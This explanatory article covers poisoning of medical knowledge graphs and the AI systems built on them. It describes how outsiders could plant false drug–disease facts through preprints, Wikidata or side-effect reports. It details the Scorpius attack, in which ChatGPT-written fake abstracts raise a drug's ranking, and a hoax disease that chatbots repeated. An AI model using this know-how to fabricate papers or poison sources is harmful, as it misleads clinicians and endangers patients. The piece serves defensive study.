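# Poisoning of medical knowledge graphs with false facts from less-trusted sources

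## What is a medical knowledge graph, and what counts as poisoning one?

A medical knowledge graph is a database that stores medical facts as a network of short statements, such as which drugs treat which diseases and which genes a drug acts on. Researchers search these graphs for new uses of existing drugs, and developers connect them to chatbots that answer medical questions. The larger graphs hold tens of millions of statements or more, too many to write by hand, so their builders gather most of them automatically from research papers and other databases. Poisoning means deliberately planting false material in one of those sources so that the graph, or a system that uses it, gives wrong results.

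### Entities, relations and triples

A knowledge graph is built from triples, each of which records one fact as (subject, relation, object). In the triple (drug X, treats, disease Y), drug X and disease Y are entities, and "treats" is the relation between them. A collection of triples forms a graph when each entity is drawn as a point and each triple as a labelled arrow. *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery*, a study of two biomedical graphs, formally defines a knowledge graph as a set of triples T ⊆ E × R × E, where E is a set of entities and R is a set of relations. This definition doesn't require triples to be true, so (drug X, treats, disease Y) is well formed even if drug X does nothing for disease Y.

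Many graphs store additional information with their triples. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how people build such graphs, lists validity times (Bob Dylan was married to Sara Lownds from 1965 to 1977), records of origin, and consistency constraints. In the survey's example, a constraint that Grammy winners who are people must be musicians rules out an entry awarding a Grammy to Jeff Bezos. A similar constraint in a medical graph could reject "gene G treats disease Y", but it would accept the invented triple "drug X treats disease Y" because drugs are the kind of thing that treats diseases.

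### From a paper to a triple

Ingestion is the process of turning material from a source into triples. In *A comprehensive large scale biomedical knowledge graph*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest examples, the building of a graph called iKraph. They first collected every abstract in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, up to May 2023. There were more than 34 million. Suppose one of these abstracts reports that drug X eased disease Y.

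Software first marks the entities in the text, such as "drug X" as a chemical and "disease Y" as a disease. Relation-extraction software then outputs the relation, if any, that the text states between them. The second step is much harder. The iKraph team won a 2021–22 contest organised by the US National Institutes of Health with scores of 0.92 out of 1 for entities and 0.63 for relations. It also won a later contest, in which entrants had to turn raw abstracts into graph entries, scoring 0.56 for finding the right pairs of entities and 0.43 when the type of relation also had to be right. Zhang and colleagues still judge their pipeline about as accurate as human annotators, based on a random sample of 50 abstracts.

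Papers may refer to the same drug by a brand name, a chemical name or an abbreviation, so builders map each name to a standard identifier. *DrugReX*, a system for finding new uses for drugs, uses the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue of medical terms in which COVID-19 has the code C5203670. DrugReX's extraction tool came with the catalogue's 2018 edition, which predates the disease, so the developers had to install the 2022 edition before it could recognize the new terms.

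Identifiers let builders merge duplicates. If twelve papers report that drug X treats disease Y, the graph stores one triple with twelve supporting records. Some builders deliberately merge less. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* describes a graph of 19,671 relationships that keeps conflicting doses and recommendations as separate statements, each traceable to a passage in a publication.

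A confidence score often comes next. iKraph's builders combine the evidence from n abstracts as

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability the software gives the relation on the strength of the i-th abstract. Three abstracts at 0.5 each give 0.875, and ten at only 0.3 give 0.97. Zhang and colleagues present this as protection against noise, on the grounds that poorly supported claims tend to appear in few papers. It is weaker protection against a liar. Each pᵢ comes from the text of an abstract, so one clearly worded false sentence can score high alone. The multiplication also assumes that the abstracts are independent pieces of evidence, and they are nothing of the kind if the same person wrote them all.

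Each triple should have provenance as well as a score, meaning a record of the source, document and method it came from. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call for provenance on every assertion in *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network*, written after a 2025 meeting of US researchers who build and use these graphs, but they concede that builders do not always manage this in practice. The last step is to publish the graph. The *KG-Microbe* team, for example, posts its graph of microbial biology as public releases that other teams can merge into their own graphs.

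A builder who imports a structured database can skip entity recognition and relation extraction, because the facts are already in rows, but must still handle mapping, merging and provenance. *BioMedGraphica* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined 43 databases this way into about 27 million relations. During mapping, one database's identifier sometimes matches several entries in the merged graph, and each match produces a separate triple. The builder also imports any mistakes in the database, and mapping can multiply them. In *BioMedGraphica*, about 53,000 protein–protein rows from one source grew to almost two million, while drug–disease links grew only from roughly 36,000 matched rows to 40,000.

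### What people use the graphs for

In *Recent Advances in Leveraging AI for Scalable and Extensible Biomedical Knowledge Management*, Zhang, Idnay and Weng (2026) found 327 relevant health studies from about fourteen months. Drug development and clinical decision support were among the leading applications.

Drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, relies on inferences from triples already in the graph. If drug X suppresses a gene and that gene promotes disease Y, drug X becomes a candidate treatment for Y even if no paper has reported testing it. The iKraph team applied this method retrospectively to each month of the COVID-19 pandemic and obtained between 600 and 1,400 candidate drugs per month. A third of those from the first two months later gained support from publications or clinical trials, though entering a trial was enough to count and many drugs in trials fail.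 *Bridging data and discovery*, a survey, describes a model called TxGNN that makes such predictions for more than 17,000 diseases, including some with no known treatment. Because these predictions combine triples, one false triple can affect conclusions about pairs of entities that the planted document never mentioned.

Developers also use graphs to support answers to medical questions. Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*, built a system on SPOKE, a graph with 160 million links. The system finds the disease named in a question, fetches the triples around that disease, turns each into a plain sentence, and gives the most relevant sentences to a language model along with the question. This improved the score of Llama-2, an open model, on a set of multiple-choice questions by 71%. The method works because the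 model uses the sentences it receives, so a false triple in the graph could lead to a false answer.

Medical knowledge graphs are also used to check claims. *Knowledge Graphs*, an earlier survey, lists detecting health misinformation among the three most common medical applications, and *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* recommends graphs as an independent check on the output of medical language models. A poisoned graph used this way could approve the false claim about drug X and flag a correct denial as an error.

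### What poisoning is and what it is not

*KEPo* (2026), a paper on attacks against systems like Soman's, defines poisoning as injecting malicious data into the original database so that false knowledge enters the graph and leads the system to harmful or erroneous output. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) defines it more broadly to include corrupted data in a model's training set as well as in a knowledge base. Both definitions require intent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, also leaves out ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy.

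A false triple such as (drug X, treats, disease Y) is often not poisoning. Researchers may have reported in good faith a benefit that a small trial found by chance. The triple may also have been true once but gone out of date because science moved on and nobody updated the graph, which Wu and colleagues call "knowledge drift". Or the software may have misread a correct paper, for example by missing the "not" in a sentence about a failed trial. And if drug X treats one rare subtype of disease Y, but the graph's builders map that subtype to the whole disease, the graph will contain a treatment claim that no author made.

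All of these leave the same triple in the graph as a deliberate lie does, so a curator cannot tell from the triple alone which one happened. Telling them apart requires the triple's provenance, and often some knowledge of who wrote the source and why.

Direct tampering is deliberate, but it bypasses the graph's sources. An intruder gets past the access controls on the server and alters stored triples, so the remedies are the usual ones of computer security. According to *RAG Safety* (2025), most earlier work on poisoned knowledge graphs added false triples directly to the graph's structure. Such experiments measure how much damage a false triple does once it is in the graph, but they don't test whether an outsider could have put it there through a source.

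Poisoning a language model's training data also differs from poisoning a knowledge graph. A false triple sits in one identifiable place, so a curator who finds it can remove it, but training spreads misinformation across the model's internal numbers, where nobody can look up the false statement and delete it. Alber and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, they found that corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

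### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST classify attacks partly by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Yang, Xu and colleagues describe the standard medical scenario in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024). A team builds a graph from millions of papers and updates it routinely. Someone who wants to promote drug X publishes a fraudulent paper. The next update includes this paper along with the genuine ones, and scientists who consult the graph about disease Y then find drug X among the relevant drugs.

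Yang and colleagues consider promotion the realistic goal, and it has an obvious commercial motive. Hiding a risk is harder for someone who can only add material, because the true triple about the drug's side effect stays in the graph. It may still be possible in some designs. When iKraph's software finds several different relations between the same two entities, the builders keep only the one with the highest combined probability, so enough false reports of a benefit could in principle displace a true report of harm. An attacker might also want to make the whole graph unreliable. *RAG Safety* mentions one such untargeted attack, which used logical rules to pick the triples with the widest influence on the rest of the graph.

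The cautious assumption is that the attacker knows a lot about the target graph. The complete iKraph graph and its code are public, and BioMedGraphica is free to download. This openness is good scientific practice, but it also lets an attacker study a copy of the target at leisure.

The attacker is an outsider who can add to a source but cannot edit the graph. For the attack to work, the builders must collect the planted document, the software must extract the intended triple from it, and the triple must change a result that a user sees. Yang and colleagues therefore treat direct insertion of a false link as an upper bound on what a planted abstract can achieve, and test the two separately. The first step is easier in the *KEPo* scenario, because the builders construct the graph from web pages that they crawl automatically.

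### Trust as a matter of degree

Here, a "trusted" source is one that is hard to add to, which depends on who can write to it and how additions are reviewed. The term doesn't describe accuracy, since an open website can be right about nearly everything and an expert-checked database contains errors. The least trusted sources are web pages that anyone can put up and nobody reviews. Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, are somewhat more trusted, followed by journals, then curated databases and clinical guidelines. *A self-correcting Agentic Graph RAG for clinical decision support in hepatology* describes a graph built from highly trusted sources, using only 53 guidelines and having experts verify what the software extracted, but it covers only the liver. Builders who want to cover all of medicine have to use less-trusted sources.

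Some experimental evidence suggests that the position on the scale matters. Yang and colleagues built one graph from peer-reviewed articles and another of the same size from preprints, and attacked both. When the attack aimed at a single disease, the preprint graph was more vulnerable, however strictly a filter screened out suspicious links. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. The comparison probably understates the value of peer review, because it starts with the planted abstract already in the collection, and review would help mainly by keeping it out. But reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes and assume the reported data are real, so a competent fabrication may get past them.

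Trust can also vary inside a single graph. Soman and colleagues kept treatment links only for drugs that had reached phase 3 trials, the large late-stage tests, and excluded links between genes and diseases that came from text mining. Filters like these depend on provenance records, which often don't go back far enough. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality*, which counts 87 sources in one graph and 47 in SPOKE, notes that most graphs do not distinguish original databases from compilations of other databases. iKraph's builders took most of their database relations from two earlier graphs, Hetionet and PrimeKG, so they were also trusting the 29 and 20 databases that those graphs had drawn on.

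## Which sources can outsiders write to, and how do they reach medical graphs?

Medical graphs draw on several kinds of material that outsiders can add to, and the obstacles to doing so differ a good deal. Someone writing a fraudulent paper has to word its sentences so that relation-extraction software reads them as intended, while an editor of the open database Wikidata can enter the triple directly.

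| Source | Who can add material | What check follows | Route into a graph | Likely false triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint servers | Almost any author who registers | Staff screen submissions briefly; no peer review | Relation extraction | (drug X, treats, disease Y) |
| Predatory journals | Authors who pay the fee | Little or no peer review | PubMed, then relation extraction | (drug X, treats, disease Y) |
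| Paper mills | Researchers who buy a manuscript | Ordinary peer review, which the mill tries to satisfy or cheat | PubMed, then relation extraction | (gene G, promotes, cancer C) |
| Facts mined from PubMed | Authors of indexed papers, indirectly | Software scores its own confidence | Bulk import | Any relation the software extracts |
| Wikidata | Almost anyone | Volunteers review edits after they appear | Import of ready-made triples | (drug X, treats, disease Y), or a wrong identifier |
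| Side-effect reports | Patients, clinicians, lawyers, manufacturers | Regulators don't require proof that the drug was the cause | Statistics over many reports | (drug X, causes, side effect Z) |
| Web pages | Anyone | None | Crawling, then relation extraction | Any relation the page states |

### Preprints, predatory journals and paper mills

A preprint server is the quickest way for an outsider to publish something that looks like science. Screeners check mainly for plagiarism, material that isn't research and claims that could endanger the public, so a sober false report about an existing drug would probably pass. Whether the report reaches a graph depends on where the builder collects papers. A graph like iKraph starts from PubMed, and when PubMed began to include preprints, it limited them to research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which keeps out most fabricated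 reports. Builders who collect preprints directly, as Yang and colleagues did for one of their two test graphs, don't have that protection.

Predatory journals charge authors to publish and do little or no peer review. Researchers have no agreed definition, so counts depend on whose list is used. *Predatory Medicine* (Saini and Saxena, 2022) cites a list from Cabell's, a company that tracks journals, with 10,406 suspected predatory titles and 10,077 legitimate ones. Most predatory journals never get into PubMed, but some do, partly because PubMed also covers a full-text archive with looser entry rules than its selective core. A graph builder who downloads all of PubMed also gets the predatory papers in it.

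Paper mills are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them, usually to researchers who need publications for a degree or a promotion. The mills also submit to legitimate journals, so a blocklist of predatory journals won't catch all their work. Many mill papers follow a formula in which a named gene makes a named cancer grow faster. That claim is already nearly a triple, so extraction software should have little trouble with it. The customers probably don't know that the graph exists, so the false triple is a by-product and the paper doesn't count as poisoning in the sense used here.

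### Predatory papers inside working systems

Saini and Saxena measured how far predatory papers had already spread through medical AI. They used lists of suspect journals to find 47,051 such papers in PubMed, then searched for the papers' identification numbers in SemMedDB, a database of relations that software had extracted from PubMed records up to June 2018. They also searched CancerMine, a text-mined database of genes' roles in cancer, and four knowledge graphs from an NIH programme.

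| Resource | Total | From predatory papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemMedDB (relations) | 97,772,561 | 256,641 | 0.26% |
| SemMed graph (rows) | 44,245,576 | 164,324 | 0.37% |
| RoboKop graph (rows) | 5,367,905 | 5,676 | 0.11% |
| Orange graph (rows) | 836,118 | 287 | 0.03% |
| RTX graph (rows) | 7,664 | 99 | 1.3% |
| CancerMine (papers) | 35,623 | 1,637 | 4.6% |

About 95% of the predatory papers had made it into SemMedDB, so ingestion filtered out very few of them. They made up 0.15% of its papers but supplied 0.26% of its relations, perhaps only because many older genuine records have no abstract to extract relations from.

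Most of these shares are small, but averages over a whole graph are a poor guide to risk because a user looks up one drug or gene at a time. In CancerMine, 33 of the 164 papers naming the gene MYCN as a driver of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, were predatory. Its only paper naming the gene ALK as a driver of small-cell lung cancer was also predatory.

Neither example shows that the fact is false. MYCN is a driver of neuroblastoma, as plenty of good papers confirm. The ALK entry looks more doubtful, but ALK is a well-known driver of *non*-small-cell lung cancer, so the software may have dropped the "non". Saini and Saxena counted facts by source and did not check whether they were true, so their figures are an upper limit on the false triples these papers contributed, and the real number could be far lower.

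CancerMine's own quality control barely changed the share of predatory papers. They made up 4.63% of the 73,099 papers in its unfiltered data and 4.60% of the papers left after filtering removed about half. This is expected, because the software scores only how clearly a sentence states a relation. About half of the predatory papers scored 0.7 or higher.

Finally, Saini and Saxena tested whether the papers reached users of mediKanren, a drug-repurposing system that reasons over SemMedDB and the NIH graphs. For most of 25 chosen diseases, genes and substances, they gave an early version 200 relations, half of them from predatory papers. One query about the cancer drug imatinib as a treatment returned eight supporting papers, five of them predatory. The test showed that mediKanren had no filter, but because half the input was predatory by design, it did not measure how often a real user would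 see such a paper. They also ran a later version on the four complete graphs and again saw predatory papers in the output, but did not report a rate. The mediKanren team acknowledged the problem.

### Retracted papers and curated databases

Journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or badly wrong, but a retraction doesn't remove the paper's claims from a database that has already extracted them. Saini and Saxena found 8,289 retractions in PubMed, and the yearly number rose from 311 in 2010 to 860 in 2019. In SemMedDB, a search for the label "Retracted:" returned 538 sentences and 398 extracted relations. The search probably missed many cases, since it could find only records whose text carried the label. Most retracted papers aren't fabrications, though. In an earlier analysis cited by Saini and Saxena, fraudulent data accounted for around 15% of retractions in open-access biomedical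 journals.

These counts cover collections that software compiles, so they don't show how many retracted or paper-mill articles support entries in expert-curated databases. RoboKop comes closest to testing this because it combines curated databases with other material, but the figure of 5,676 rows doesn't separate the two. A curator who reads a paper before entering its claim should catch nonsense and misreadings, but may miss a competent fabrication because curators have no more access to the raw data than peer reviewers do. If the curator accepts the fabricated claim, a graph builder has less reason to doubt the false triple than if software had mined it from the same paper, because an expert has approved it.

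### Wikidata and side-effect reports

Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, stores facts on every subject, including which drugs treat which conditions, as triples with standard identifiers. Almost anyone can add a triple, and it appears at once. Editors are supposed to give a reference but can leave it out. Graph builders import facts from Wikidata and also use it to match identifiers between databases. A wrong identifier on one drug's page could therefore lead them to merge that drug with another, and every triple about either drug would then apply to both.

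Volunteers and automated tools look for bad edits to Wikidata after they are made, and the public edit history shows which account made each change. A false claim about a prominent drug may not last long. But a graph builder usually downloads a copy of the database, and a false triple in that copy stays in the graph until the next import, even if a volunteer removes it from Wikidata an hour later.

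Reports of suspected side effects work quite differently. The US Food and Drug Administration collects them in a database called FAERS. A patient, doctor or lawyer can file one, and manufacturers must pass on many of the reports they receive. Nobody has to show that the drug caused the problem. Since a single report means very little, analysts compare how often a complaint comes up for one drug and for all others. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

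PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about drug X that mention side effect Z, and b is the number that do not. The numbers c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If 3% of drug X's reports and 1% of other drugs' reports mention liver failure, the ratio is 3, and a builder might store (drug X, causes, liver failure).

False reports of liver failure would raise a and could make a safe drug look dangerous, which might benefit a competitor. False reports of other complaints would raise b and lower the ratio, which could in principle hide a real risk. Drugs with few reports are the most vulnerable to both. Honest reports can also distort the counts, because patients and lawyers report a side effect more often after a news story or lawsuit publicises it. The ratio then rises even though the drug is no more dangerous than before.

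### Web pages and an invented disease

Builders who take material from the web can protect themselves by choosing sites in advance. The makers of the graph PrimeKG did this when they used material from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. Using an automatic crawler, as in the *KEPo* scenario, removes that protection.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes an experiment that shows how little it can take to get a medical falsehood from open sources into AI systems. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, in which computer screens supposedly cause sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints about it. That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and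 relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that mentioned bixonimania by name, but others were to general questions about discoloured eyelids. The second kind is worse because those users had never heard of the disease until a chatbot suggested it.

The team had made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and the team thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise in the papers and stated in at least one that it was made up. Some scientists cited the preprints anyway. One of the citing papers passed peer review at the journal *Cureus*, which retracted it in March 2026. The preprint server has also removed both hoax preprints.

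This was a test of chatbots, so it doesn't show that a knowledge graph would have taken in the same material. It is also weak evidence about preprints in particular, because the first preprint went up on 26 April 2024 and at least some of the April answers may have come from the blog posts.

A graph might well have excluded bixonimania by accident, because an invented disease has no standard identifier. But this wouldn't stop a lie about a real drug and a real disease, which both have identifiers. The jokes in the acknowledgements wouldn't have helped either, because extraction software typically processes only abstracts, sentence by sentence.

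The citations are a more serious problem for graphs than for chatbots. If a genuine paper repeats a planted claim, the software extracts the claim again, and a formula like iKraph's counts the repetition as independent evidence.

### How many graphs use open sources?

*Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality*, a 2025 review by Cortes and colleagues, lists the sources of 16 biomedical graphs. Curated databases appear most often. Nine graphs import DrugBank, a curated database of drugs, and seven import SIDER, which takes side effects from drug labels. SemMedDB, FAERS and Wikipedia are each listed for only one graph, and Wikidata for none. Two graphs import ClinVar, where laboratories submit their interpretations of genetic variants and each entry shows how much review it has had.

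These figures probably make the graphs look more closed than they are, partly because text mining is hard to see in them. The reviewers put text-mined data that didn't come from a named database in a category called "other", together with experimental data, and five graphs have data in that category. One of the five, GNBR, consists entirely of relations mined from papers, yet it counts as having a single source.

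Material from the public can also reach a graph indirectly, through other databases. Wikipedia is a source for DrugMechDB, a curated database of how drugs work, and DrugMechDB is a source for ROBOKOP. ROBOKOP also imports the Monarch graph, which is compiled from other databases. Another graph, Bioteque, doesn't list FAERS as a source but does list OFFSIDES, a database of side effects that researchers derived from FAERS reports. In some of these chains, an expert or a statistical filter screens the material before it reaches the graph, so a false statement on Wikipedia would not automatically get through. But a builder who wanted to exclude everything the public can edit would have to look beyond the graph's list of direct sources.

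Many graphs import the same curated databases, so an error in DrugBank could spread to nine of the 16 graphs, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation. Some of the nine may not import the error, though, because builders often take different parts of the same source. ROBOKOP and Monarch, for example, often use different tables in the databases they share.

### Could a builder trace and remove a false triple?

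Once a curator suspects a source, they need to find every triple that came from it and warn anyone who has used them. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* gives some idea of how often this would be possible. Six reviewers scored the graphs on access, provenance, documentation, updating and evaluation, and looked at licences separately. For each graph, one reviewer examined the website, code repository and publications, and a second person checked the result. A graph that only partly met a criterion still got a full "yes". The reviewers also relied on the builders' documentation and did not inspect the code or data files in depth, so a "yes" doesn't guarantee that the provenance records are correct.

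On provenance, the reviewers asked whether builders list their sources with versions or dates, whether each node and link carries its source, and how builders handle duplicates, among other things. They often had to piece the answers together from papers, websites and code, and they concluded that even graphs that seem to follow good practice often obscure information that outsiders need. They could not establish the full list of sources for EmBiology, a commercial graph behind a paywall. They also warned that provenance is lost when a team publishes only embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model learns from a graph. Someone who received only the embeddings would have no triples to look up and no sources to check.

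Nine of the 16 graphs had clearly identified stable versions, and nine kept earlier versions available with documented changes. Without old versions, an investigator can't easily work out when a false triple first appeared or which published studies relied on it. Only seven graphs had a public tracker where an outsider could report an error, although all but one named a contact. Three graphs (Monarch, Clinical KG and RTX-KG2) met all five criteria for updates and versioning.

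RTX-KG2 was the only one of the 16 graphs to score "yes" on everything, and also the only one that imports SemMedDB, which includes thousands of predatory papers. Good documentation evidently doesn't keep bad material out, but because RTX-KG2 records the source of each link, a cautious user can remove everything that came from SemMedDB and keep the rest.

### Has anyone done this on purpose?

The work described so far documents pollution that nobody aimed at a graph, and tests by researchers, but no deliberate attack on a medical knowledge graph in real use. Saini and Saxena traced real predatory papers that had reached working systems, but they describe this pollution as presumably untargeted. They also mention deliberate frauds such as that of Scott Reuben, an anaesthesiologist who faked data in 21 studies, though he set out to deceive journals and other doctors rather than a graph.

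Bixonimania is the closest thing to a real attack, since researchers deliberately planted false medical information and commercial products repeated it to the public. But the researchers were running a test, and their targets were chatbots. Yang and colleagues did attack medical graphs, but only ones they had built for the experiment.

Less direct evidence comes from *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical attacks on health-care AI. It reports that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a system, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, and that the number of samples matters more than their share of the data. These figures are for models that learn from training data, such as image classifiers and language models,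 and the scenarios assume an insider with routine access, so the figures can't be applied to an outsider who plants a paper to get false facts into a graph. The number of false papers probably still matters more than their share of a graph's sources, because ten false papers about a rare disease can outnumber the genuine ones however large the rest of the graph is.

The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because few people have reason to investigate who wrote the paper behind one obscure claim among millions in a graph. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from scenarios rather than real cases, that poisoning of health-care AI would commonly go unnoticed for six to twelve months, and sometimes for years.

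Attacks have also become easier to attempt. Saini and Saxena warned in 2022 that text generators like GPT-3 might soon make it practical to produce targeted fake papers in bulk. They expected rare diseases to be affected most because there is little genuine research to check claims against. Today's language models write far more convincing papers than GPT-3 could, though an attacker still has more to do after writing one.

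## How can one planted paper change which drugs a graph recommends?

Yang and colleagues wrote a program called Scorpius that generates a fake abstract to promote a drug for a target disease. They mixed each fake with 3,818,528 real abstracts, rebuilt the graph, and checked where the drug ranked among treatments for that disease. One fake abstract was often enough to put the drug in the top ten.

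### The pipeline that Scorpius attacked

The real abstracts came from Medline, the main part of PubMed. The team turned them into triples using a method from *A global network of biomedical relationships derived from text* (Percha and Altman, 2018). Software marks the drugs, genes and diseases in each sentence. A second program then works out the sentence's grammar and finds the shortest chain of words joining two of the names. In "Drug X, given twice daily, cured disease Y in most patients", the chain runs from drug X through "cured" to disease Y. Percha and Altman grouped similar chains, and annotators assigned the common ones to 32 themes, such as treatment. The software can then identify the relation in a new sentence by looking up its chain.

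Everything off the chain is lost, including the dose, the number of patients, and usually the word "not", because it attaches to the verb and doesn't lie between the two names. *A large-scale evaluation of NLP-derived chemical-gene/protein relationships from the scientific literature* notes that Percha and Altman's graph, GNBR, has no labels for how factual a statement is. GNBR also leaves out a large proportion of sentences because their wording fits none of the themes. Conventional wording therefore matters more than good evidence in getting a planted sentence into the graph.

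The graph that Yang and colleagues built this way contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Their setup resembles real research practice. *A Literature-Based Knowledge Graph Embedding Method for Identifying Drug Repurposing Opportunities* also applied link prediction to GNBR to search for rare-disease treatments, and identified 2,779 rare diseases in that graph.

### How link prediction scores a drug

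Link prediction gives every entity and relation an embedding, a list of numbers, and combines three of these lists into a score for each possible triple. Yang and colleagues tried three scoring methods. The simplest, DistMult, comes from an unrelated team, Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*. Its score is

score(u, r, v) = Σᵢ uᵢrᵢvᵢ = u₁r₁v₁ + u₂r₂v₂ + …

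where u is the drug's list, r the relation's and v the disease's. To find treatments for disease Y, the software computes this score for every drug with r set to "treats" and sorts the results.

In an invented example with lists of only two numbers, suppose "treats" is (1, 2) and disease Y is (3, 1). Multiplying them position by position gives 3 and 2, so a drug's score for Y is three times its first number plus twice its second.

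| Drug | Embedding | Score for disease Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | (2, 1) | 8 |
| Drug B | (1, 2) | 7 |
| Drug C | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Drug X, before the planted link | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Drug X, after the planted link | (1.5, 2) | 8.5 |

Drug X starts in last place. Then a planted paper adds the triple (drug X, treats, disease Y), and the builders retrain the model on the updated graph. Training adjusts the embeddings so that triples in the graph score higher than the same triples with another entity swapped in. In the version that Yang and colleagues used, training tries to increase the fraction

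exp(score of the recorded drug) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all candidates

Among the four drugs in the example, X's fraction is about 0.2% before retraining, so the new triple fits very badly and causes a large change in the embeddings. X's score rises fastest when its two numbers increase in the ratio 3 to 2. Moving X this way from (0, 1) to (1.5, 2) raises its fraction to 54% and ranks it first. In real training, the embeddings of disease Y, "treats" and the other drugs would also shift.

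The move also affects diseases that the paper doesn't mention. Suppose disease Z, which is related to Y, has the embedding (2, 1). Drugs A and B each score 6 for Z. The attack raises X's score from 2 to 7, so X ranks first for Z too.

How far X moves depends on what else the graph records about it, because every other triple about X also pulls its numbers towards values that fit that triple. If the other triples cut the move to a tenth of its size, X ends up at (0.15, 1.1), scores 2.65 and stays last.

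Such rankings are only a rough guide even on clean data. When Yang, Yih and colleagues hid known facts from a general-knowledge graph, DistMult ranked the correct entity in the top ten 57.7% of the time, and the more complicated methods they compared it with did worse.

### Inserting one link directly

Yang and colleagues first left out the fake paper and inserted one false link between the promoted drug and the target disease. This raised the share of promoted drugs in the top ten for the target disease from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share in first place from 0.3% to 48.2%. The researchers describe no filter in this test, so the figures apply to an undefended graph. DistMult and the related method ComplEx were more affected than the third method, ConvE. ConvE stores much of what it learns in numbers shared across the whole graph, so one new link changes less.

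This result is partly expected, because the false triple becomes part of the training data and training is meant to give such triples high scores. Even so, more than a third of the drugs missed the top ten. The test does show that the ranking doesn't account for how little evidence supports a link.

The team also tried to make a drug more prominent in the graph as a whole, without aiming at any one disease. For this they ranked drugs by PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for web pages. Each node's importance is

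PR(v) = (1 − λ)/N + λ Σ PR(u)/O(u)

where N is the number of nodes, λ is a constant between 0 and 1, the sum covers every node u that points to v, and O(u) is the number of links leaving u. A single link can therefore help a lot if it comes from an important node with few other outgoing links. The drugs' rankings rose with one added link and kept rising with more, until the gains levelled off at about ten links. The ten drugs that gained most included some very obscure ones, such as azaperone, a sedative for pigs, and N-tritylmorpholine, a snail poison. Four of the ten reached the top ten with only four links. But this ranking measures general prominence, so a high place in it doesn't amount to a recommendation for any patient.

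### Planting one abstract

An outsider who can only publish papers also needs the extraction software to pick up the false link. Yang and colleagues tested this step separately with a crude method. They sampled 2,000 drug–disease pairs with no link between them, took a real abstract for each, and replaced the drug and disease it named with the sampled pair. In the paper's illustration, a trial of an eye treatment becomes a trial of "Nucleotide" for aspermia, the absence of semen. No doctor would take that abstract seriously, but each of the four extraction programs they tried, including the GNBR method, connected at least 30% of the pairs.

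They then replaced other words in the abstracts at random. The programs still connected at least 20% of the pairs with 60% of the words replaced, so the programs evidently need very little sensible text around the two names. The test ended at extraction, before any filter on the graph would apply, so the 30% figure does not account for any defence. The test also did not measure whether the extracted links would have changed a ranking.

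Scorpius is the more careful version. It selects a link that the graph lacks, has ChatGPT write an abstract claiming the link exists, and then has BioBART, a smaller language model for biomedical text, rewrite the abstract. The link doesn't have to join the promoted drug to the target disease. Scorpius considers entities near both, estimates how much each possible link would raise the drug's score, and favours links that look plausible.

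The effect can be indirect. In the paper's example, a fake abstract raises the ranking of pregabalin, a painkiller, as a treatment for pterygium, a growth on the surface of the eye. The abstract reports that pregabalin inhibits the protein elastin in a study of clogged arteries in mice, and it doesn't mention eyes. A sceptical scientist who searched for papers about pregabalin and pterygium would therefore not find it.

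The researchers reran the extraction and ranking on the full collection for each fake abstract. They report that a single abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The figure for direct insertion is lower, at 64.3%, even though the researchers treat insertion as an upper bound on what an abstract can achieve. The two figures most likely describe different groups, with the 71.3% covering only pairs that already ranked in the top 1,000. If so, the result does not show that one abstract can lift 71.3% of all drugs into the top ten.

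Yang and colleagues don't say which defence level the 71.3% belongs to. They tested Scorpius against a filter that removes suspicious links before ranking, at three levels of strictness. Ranks improved substantially at the low and medium levels (P < 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶ and P < 2 × 10⁻³²), but the improvement was less prominent at the high level. P-values this small rule out chance but don't measure how far the drugs rose. The 71.3% is therefore best read as a result for a graph with little or no filtering.

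When the target was a single disease, Scorpius did almost as well as inserting the false fact directly into the graph, so having to write a paper and get software to read it was evidently a small obstacle in this pipeline. The difference was larger when the aim was to make a drug prominent in general.

### Why the majority vote did not help

The pipeline contained a step that looks like a safeguard. If sentences state different relations between the same two entities, the software keeps the relation that most of them state. For example, if 200 sentences report that drug X causes disease Y as a side effect and one planted sentence reports that X treats Y, the software keeps the side-effect relation.

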